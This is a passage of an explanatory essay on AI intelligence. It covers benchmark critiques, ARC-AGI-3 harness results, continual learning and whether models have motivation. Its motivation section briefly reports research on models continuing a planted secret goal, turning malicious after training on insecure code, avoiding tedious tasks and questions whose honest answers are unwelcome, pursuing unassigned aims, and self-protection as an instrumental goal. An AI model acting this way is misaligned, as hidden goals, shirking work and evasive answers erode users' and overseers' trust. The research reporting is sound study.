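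Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said of course not, because a gigantic look-up table could produce the same output without any intelligence. He considers it irrelevant that such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe. He is right that intelligence is not by definition just a matter of behaviour. But a look-up table is one of the few mechanisms we can rule out for an actual language model, so the mere possibility of one does little to weaken the evidence from behaviour.

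### Denials that nothing could refute

Gilestro believes that many denials of machine intelligence only look like scientific claims. In what he calls the mimicry trap, a critic concedes a machine's performance but calls it imitation, and names no evidence that would change the verdict. He finds the same pattern in research on animals. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water rolled whichever ball was closest, rather than simply copying what they had seen. According to Gilestro, sceptics have responded to each such finding by insisting that insects only have reflexes.

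Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Thomas Jefferson identified no technical faults in them but denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the structure of the arguments, and that nothing in the AI debate resembles the wrongs of slavery.

He challenges sceptics to name a test that a model would have to pass before they stopped calling its behaviour mimicry. The test must be one that someone could run, and passing it must count equally as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Sceptics must also choose the test in advance, so that they can't replace it once a model passes.

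Gilestro thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence, fails this challenge. Floridi holds that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of texts, so they aren't intelligent. But he doesn't specify any observation that would show that a model was processing meanings. Vannacci's letter has much the same problem. Marcus avoids it because his standard, reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, can be measured.

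The charge shows only that some arguments against machine intelligence don't depend on evidence, not that any model is intelligent. It also doesn't count against someone who says that models lack conscious experience and admits that no exam could show otherwise. That person may well be right, but their claim gives no reason to expect models to do worse on exams. Gilestro himself accepts that doubts about grounding are reasonable as long as the sceptic says what would settle them.

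### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues designed a test of functional understanding. GPT-4o, for instance, could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

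Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. An examiner can pick a few questions that a person would get all right only by understanding the concept. They call these questions a keystone set. But a model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, so it could answer the whole keystone set correctly and still get other questions wrong. That would help explain why exams predict less about models than about people.

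The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed to produce a suitable example about 40% of the time and failed to edit one as instructed about as often. When deciding whether something was an example, they had an error score of 0.55, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing.

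These are failures of understanding in the functional sense, regardless of one's view about consciousness. The contrast with people is less certain because it depends on the assumption that someone who can define a concept can nearly always apply it. Many teachers would disagree, having met students who can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then argue for finishing a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

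Reasoning models already did better on a related check, in which a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit. On a scale like the one for classification, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored above 0.6, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 0.1. Nobody seems to have published results on the full test for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is Humanity's First Exam, which includes close variants of each question. Astra's high score on it suggests that such gaps have become much rarer but have not disappeared.

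### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

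On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and close to that point the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made hardly any difference. Many readers took these results as proof that the reasoning was fake.

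A small, constant risk of error on each move is enough to cause a sudden collapse, even when the reasoning is real, because a solution counts only if every move is right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Few people could write out a thousand moves without a slip either, even if they understood the puzzle perfectly.

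Alex Lawsen raised other objections to the design within days, in a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models lost points for not solving them. This objection is decisive for those puzzles. Lawsen also objected that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. This objection is weaker, because a ten-disk solution at ten tokens a move needs only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, the models wrote one, but this proves little because the program appears in many textbooks.

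In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments. They found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, but easily solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones. So the models did have a weakness, mostly in carrying out a long procedure exactly.

Better software has since largely overcome this problem. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They had a small language model work out one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is no evidence that the model could have discovered it. But it does show that asking for a very long solution in one go was a poor test of what such systems can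 do.

### How a lack of understanding would show

*Against LLM reductionism* points out that calling models pattern matchers or look-up tables is partly a prediction. If they have learned only shallow patterns, they should generalize badly to cases unlike their training data, whether or not they are conscious. A sceptic who means this should expect models to fail in certain ways, such as solving a problem but not the same problem in an unfamiliar setting, or explaining a principle and then breaking it.

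The record is mixed. The Potemkin results and GPT-4o's difficulties with rhyme are failures of this kind. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are successes, and it is hard to see how it could have achieved them without transferring something it had learned elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a single odd mistake doesn't by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence. A better guide is whether a model's accuracy falls when a problem changes in ways that a person who understood it would ignore.

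Many AI researchers expected the failures to persist. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, and their opinion deserves some weight. But they were judging methods that used less reinforcement learning and simpler harnesses than today's. One can also doubt that scaling is enough without believing that anything essential to understanding is missing.

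Conscious understanding is different, because its absence would predict these failures only if the abilities depend on it. Even if someone proved that Astra has no experiences, it would still solve the same games, and its Lean proofs would still be correct.

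## Can current systems learn new things as people do?

GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is the best evidence so far that a language model can cope with something new. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what information Astra already had when it started. Learning a job is also different because workers have to retain what they learn, while a model can master a game without retaining anything from it.

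### Skill and the ability to acquire it

When somebody plays chess very well, we assume that she is intelligent. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why this is reasonable for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have learned it with a general ability that would have worked on many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, so Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and regards the skills themselves as its product. In simplified form, his measure is

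intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalizing is how much a task differs from what the learner has encountered before. Chollet defines this and the other quantities in his formula using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, which no general method can calculate exactly. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring actual systems.

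A model's broad knowledge is a confounding factor in almost every exam, because it raises the score and we could mistake it for the ability to learn. Suppose two people reach the same standard after a Spanish course, but one of them grew up speaking Portuguese. We would credit the other with more talent for languages. A model that has read about almost everything is like the Portuguese speaker. As Chollet puts it, developers with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill.

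Efficiency can't be all we mean by intelligence, though. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, favors the definition but questions whether it captures the whole intuitive notion. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the rate at which a system acquires useful structure from the stock it already has. A deployed model that has stopped learning has a rate of zero but still has some intelligence, just as a professor who learned nothing this year is still clever. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is all we want from the system. For example, a patient with a rash needs a correct diagnosis, regardless of how many textbooks it took to produce it.

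### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of 135 games designed to make prior knowledge useless. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player needs only a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

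The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public in San Francisco and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. On this basis, the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

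For each level that a player finishes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking longer.

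A system that finished every level but needed ten times as many moves as people would score 1%, so the score isn't the share of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* made this point at the launch, when the baseline was even stricter, the second-best of the ten players.

### From half a percent to 99.9%

The best verified scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, rose very quickly during 2026.

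| Month | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes that model's lead to strong logical reasoning. A few days later, OpenAI argued that its own model had performed worse because of the standard harness.

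OpenAI's researchers looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The researchers kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part of the record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

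The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. Opus 5's score is from the harder, semi-private set. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

In a response that The Decoder added to its report, Chollet said general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He would rule out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The designer of such a harness may be supplying much of the intelligence. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a custom harness and 97.1% with one, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the same harness.

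In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more ambitious harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. They report a score of 99% with two Claude models, without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified the score, and the harness reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. The score also covers only the public games, on which even a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100%.

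The adapter in Astra's September test is permitted under Chollet's distinction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings OpenAI changed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in scores was largest when Astra did little reasoning. On the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98% with the adapter. On the games it solved with both, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

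Constantin (2026) makes this objection in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the same two settings took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, on easier games, so the model must account for most of the distance to 99.9%. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move and continue from notes.

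### What the result shows about learning

ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player, but not necessarily the best one. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and acknowledges that this was wrong for frontier models. Astra's method of taking notes may partly explain its efficiency. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

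The human players were much cheaper than Astra. They cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game.

A harder problem, which Chollet's definition was meant to solve, is that a model may have practiced for the test. ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since before Astra's release, and a company could have trained its model on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar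 way. Ning thinks these results fit training on games of the same type, although the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice of this kind Astra had. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so it can't simply have memorized solutions, and working out new rules in fewer moves than people is real learning. But we can only guess at the denominator in Chollet's formula, which depends on prior practice. The amount of practice the human players had is also unknown, and many of them must have played video games.

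ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its position could still look like a change of standard, because it had written in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. But passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

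The result does count against the stronger claim that AI does not have general intelligence but only "a lot of different skills", as Chollet put it in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026). The *ARC-AGI-3* paper likewise argued that models reason well only in fields where they already have knowledge and where answers can be checked during training. Astra did well in games that require almost no knowledge. Unless heavy practice explains this, one of its skills must be learning unfamiliar rules.

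Little new evidence has appeared in the months since. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), published in November, reports a score of 16.53 on hidden games in the foundation's public competition. Competition entries run for at most nine hours without internet access, so they can't use a model like Astra, and the scores aren't comparable. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists launch benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra. The list doesn't include ARC-AGI-3, where a score of 99.9% had left almost no room for improvement. He complains that the new model solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted. ARC games don't test that ability, because the player's aim is always to win.

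### What happens to a manager's correction

Astra's weights do not change during a game. Everything it learns while playing is in its input, hidden reasoning or notes. Researchers call this in-context learning, which is different from learning that lasts.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, and the manager tells the agent not to promise a delivery date until the warehouse has confirmed one. A new employee would probably learn this after being told once or twice. Whether the agent keeps following the instruction depends on where it is stored.

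The correction enters the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, but the model's weights stay the same. As long as the correction remains in the window, the agent can apply it intelligently. For example, it may also avoid promising a date for collecting an old sofa. But a new conversation starts with an empty window. In a very long conversation, truncation may cut the correction off, or compaction may shorten it to "check delivery dates" and lose the part about the warehouse.

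The harness can also save the correction as a note and load it into later conversations. This makes the correction last, and notes have some advantages over human memory. The manager can read, fix or delete the note, and a thousand copies of the agent can start using it at once. However, someone or something has to find the right note when it is needed. The harness can load all the notes if there are ten, but with ten thousand it has to search, and it may miss a note about delivery dates when a customer asks when she will be able to sit down. Notes are also limited to what someone manages to put into words.

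The last possibility is for the shop or the developer to train the model further on examples of the correct behaviour. A single sentence is rarely enough, so this takes many varied examples, and too many similar ones might teach the agent never to mention dates at all. The model may also learn a fact in one direction only, as in the reversal curse. And a developer can't put the rule into weights that all its customers share, because another shop may want its agent to give estimates. Each shop would need its own set of weights, or at least a small add-on.

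GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025 because it lacked this sort of lasting memory. The main disagreement is over how much notes can make up for that lack. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once, and after a mistake you send him away and write instructions for the next one. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker on the first try.

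The comparison works best for skills that depend on practice and feel, such as calming an angry customer, which hardly anyone could write a program for. It works less well where an agent can save a working program. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A saved program doesn't need to be relearned, so for tasks like this the next "student" inherits the skill rather than just a description of it.

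### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use, without a separate retraining run. The obvious approach would be to train the model a little after every correction. Researchers have known about the main obstacle to this since 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with the number one, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums with two. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost its ability to do the first. They called this catastrophic interference, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

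Training a network on new examples can make it forget old ones because it stores many things in the same weights, and nothing in the new training protects what it learned before. People forget too, but learning to add two doesn't usually make a child forget how to add one.

One remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new. This works well for developers, who still have the old data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues updated models with large amounts of new text and a small share of old text, and these models performed as well as models retrained from scratch on all the text. Forgetting is therefore not much of a barrier when a developer makes an occasional large update, but small, frequent updates for one user are harder.

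Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old training, F_i estimates how much the old performance depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The method lets unimportant weights change freely but pulls important ones back toward their old values. A network trained this way learned several Atari games in turn without losing the earlier ones, though it played worse than a separate network for each game would have. The protection also limits new learning, since a network that protects everything can't learn anything new.

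Developers can freeze a model's original weights and train a small add-on, or change only the few weights that a new fact needs. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a small model new facts, then retested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, 71% with a common type of add-on, and only 11% when they updated a few slots in a special memory layer. The model learned the new facts equally well in each case.

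A model can also prepare its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage as a list of implications and then trained it on the list. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But training on further passages made its answers about earlier ones worse.

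These results are promising, but the tasks are modest. Remembering a few facts from a passage is much easier than learning from six months in a furniture shop, where there are thousands of corrections, some of which contradict each other and others of which go out of date. In late 2026, there still seems to be no public evidence of a commercial system that turns one user's corrections into lasting skills in its weights. In practice, users get notes and a new model every few months. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after less than eleven weeks, but a new model's improvements are general and don't include information about the warehouse.

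Lasting learning may not have to take place in a model's weights. The brain seems to use two systems, according to a theory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the cortex absorbs them slowly over many repetitions, which keeps them from overwriting older knowledge. In an AI system, notes could play a role similar to the hippocampus, and periodic retraining a role similar to the cortex. But there is still no reliable way to retrain a system on its notes from a particular workplace.

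### A hundred million words

People also seem to learn from far less data. Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure for Astra, but Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of an English word per token, that is 11.7 trillion words:

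11,700,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 117,000

The model was trained on at least 117,000 times as many words as the child heard. Hearing that many words at the child's pace would take about 1.5 million years.

However, the ratio compares a model and a child who learned very different things. Few 13-year-olds can write legal briefs in German or explain organic chemistry, and much of the model's training text covered subjects like these. The gap is smaller for learning English alone. In the competition's first round, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer did better on its language tests than some models trained on trillions. They still did worse than people on many tests, and most were trained on the same text many times.

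A child also receives much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that about 100 trillion bytes have passed through a four-year-old's optic nerves, which is more than the text used to train the largest language models. Most of what we see from one second to the next is nearly identical, so this number greatly overstates how much there is to learn from and makes the child look much less efficient than it should. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, with only modest delays, so vision can't explain most of the difference in learning language.

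Others point out that evolution has done part of the training. Babies are born with a brain already organized for learning about objects and people, which Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge. The size of the human genome limits how much this can explain. Its roughly three billion letters could hold at most 750 megabytes, while the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. Evolution can't have stored a lifetime of knowledge in the genome, but it could have supplied a very good way of learning, which might take up little space.

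It may be fairer to say that language models learn very slowly during pretraining and quickly afterwards. Astra needed a vast amount of data before it could learn a new game in fewer moves than people, and Gemini 1.5 needed a vast amount before it could pick up some Kalamang from one grammar and a dictionary. Pretraining happens once, and every later user benefits from it.

The need for so much data is not a great handicap in English or programming, where the text already exists, but it is for a firm that has handled only forty insurance claims of a certain type and cannot produce millions more. An apprentice can become quite good at such claims by working through those forty. A model can read all forty at once and may well handle the next claim better than she does, but it will handle the claim after that without any knowledge of the earlier ones unless the software around it keeps the files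 or someone retrains it.

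## Do current systems have motivation, and does capability require it?

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that AI systems want nothing. An apprentice who works through forty insurance claims, by contrast, gets better at them partly because she wants to, perhaps because she hopes to keep her job or hates asking for help. Whether the premise is true, and whether it matters to what the systems can do, depends on what "wanting" means.

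### Feeling, steering and choosing goals

Motivation in a behavioural sense is a stable disposition to steer towards an outcome. A thirsty person shows it when she tries the kitchen tap because the one in the bathroom is broken. She also consciously feels an urge to drink, but behavioural motivation doesn't require any feelings. A chess program has this kind of motivation, because it heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does. But it never sets itself goals that nobody gave it, as people do when they decide to learn the cello.

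Brain damage can remove some kinds of motivation while leaving ability intact. In 1989, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who had lost much of their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. People with this condition may sit for hours doing nothing, yet perform a task well when asked.

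### What motivation does for people

Much human motivation starts in the body. When blood sugar falls, we feel hungry and look for food, which brings the level back up. Biologists call this kind of self-regulation homeostasis. Curiosity and social needs are less obviously tied to survival, but they also motivate people. The mathematician Andrew Wiles came across Fermat's Last Theorem when he was ten, and as an adult he worked on it for about seven years, mostly in secret. He chose the problem because it fascinated him, and that fascination kept him focused and working through years of failure.

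*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Players got no extra reward for learning recipes and didn't know that a test would follow, so they could have brewed the same easy potion over and over. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, and their approaches varied a lot. Most of the models either repeated a single recipe once they had found it or did surprisingly badly.

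The models were from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they had the newer GPT-5.4 play the game on a website like the one people had used. Repeating a known recipe makes sense for a system trained to succeed, because the recipe works every time, but the player learns nothing about the other five potions by doing so.

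### Nothing at stake

Most agents start when a person sends a request and stop when the task is done. Between requests, the model is a file of numbers that isn't running. It doesn't get hungry or bored, and it loses nothing when it fails a task.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, see this as a serious limitation. They observe that researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals these are. In their view, an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should aim to preserve itself. They propose robots made of soft materials with built-in sensors, so that a robot could detect and repair a cut in its skin. Signals about its own condition would then act as feelings do in animals.

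Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their prediction that such a robot "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters", without a programmer having to foresee each one. They also think advanced human thought grew out of abilities that first evolved to keep bodies alive.

Human thought may well have arisen that way, but that doesn't mean it's the only way thought can arise. Language models have become very good at mathematics with no body to protect. Nor is regulating an internal state enough to produce that ability, since bacteria do it too. The proposal is more convincing for a robot that has to work alone in a mine for months, because it must notice when a motor is overheating. Even that robot might not need survival as its basic goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason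 to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it is broken.

### Playing a character that wants something

Chatbots sometimes produce sentences about wanting to survive. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains such sentences as role-play. Many characters in novels and film scripts fear death, and a model that has learned to continue these texts can continue a conversation as one of those characters would. On this view, the model has no desires of its own, and the character's desires are fictional, like Hamlet's.

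Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object usually hasn't settled on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A model with hidden notes could write an object down at the start. They think a chatbot's character is similarly unsettled, which is why users can draw it into a very different role.

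When a model states a goal, that may be very weak evidence that it has that goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, mentioning a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this. But a machine obsessed with paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so it is a likely way for the text to continue.

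Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had only been pretrained, and left open how much reinforcement learning changes their account. Marks and colleagues extend the account to finished products, proposing that later training refines one particular character, the Assistant, including its preferences and goals. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training would make the character more malicious in general. The effect went away when the prompts in the training examples openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the model also has aims apart from the character's.

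Whether a goal belongs to the model or to its character makes little difference to questions about capability. If an agent plays a persistent accountant well enough to find a missing invoice, the client gets the invoice either way. Shanahan and colleagues admit that the distinction between acting for oneself and role-playing it becomes unclear once a system can affect the world, for example by sending emails.

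### Preferences that hold together

Reinforcement learning can produce such persistence. An agent learning to repair programs scores nothing if it gives up after the first error message, but sometimes succeeds if it reads the message and tries again. Training therefore makes it more likely to keep trying. This is motivation in the behavioural sense, directed at whatever scored well in training.

Models may also have broader preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose these numbers to fit the model's choices as closely as possible:

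P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot's average value is 1, the property right's is 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of values predicts nearly all of its choices.

The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

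Coherent answers are weaker evidence of motivation than they seem, because a model could learn a consistent ranking of outcomes from text, just as it learns to rank countries by area. Researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), these preferences survive rewording and translation into seven languages but change with the deployment setting.

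In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. In one experiment, a model could do either a short or a long version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Models tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers have no obvious reason to train models to dislike tedious work, since many customers want AI to do it.

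More capable models again had more coherent preferences, but several models also had a strong tendency to pick whichever option came first or second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest tendency, the link between capability and coherence weakened for everyday questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks. They argue that the choices had real consequences for the models, because the models had to do the work. Different choices did lead to different output, but whether any of this matters to a model is in dispute.

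If these preferences worked like human desires, models should work harder for something they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They measured each model's preferences between outcomes such as government policies or saving the lives of different groups. Then they asked the models for essays, translations and other texts for a supposed competition, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Three AI judges compared pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

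| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against one ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no reliable difference to the quality of their writing. A plea for effort clearly improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Their texts also got worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so they did take the sponsor's plans into account, which counts against the explanation that they didn't believe in the sponsor. This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes coherently without having any drive to bring them about, at least in short writing tasks.

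### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop and gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator. He told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the notes it wrote at the end of one cycle became the input for the next.

GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all three of their runs. One o3 agent read about how ants find routes, proposed a search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark bad paths, wrote the code, and found four bugs by working through it step by step. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all of its runs. Other agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead.

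These agents did set goals in a sense, but with a lot of help. The software restarted them after every cycle, and the instructions described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to actively choose what to explore. Such instructions amount to a task, though a very open one. Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from training on human writing. None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after the session. In a test in July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents pursued aims that nobody had assigned them.

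This behaviour can't show whether any model feels a desire, and asking the models doesn't help. Szeider had all six models rate how much conscious experience the agents had, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3. Ratings of a single run could range from 1 to 9, depending on which model gave them.

### Does intelligence need goals of its own?

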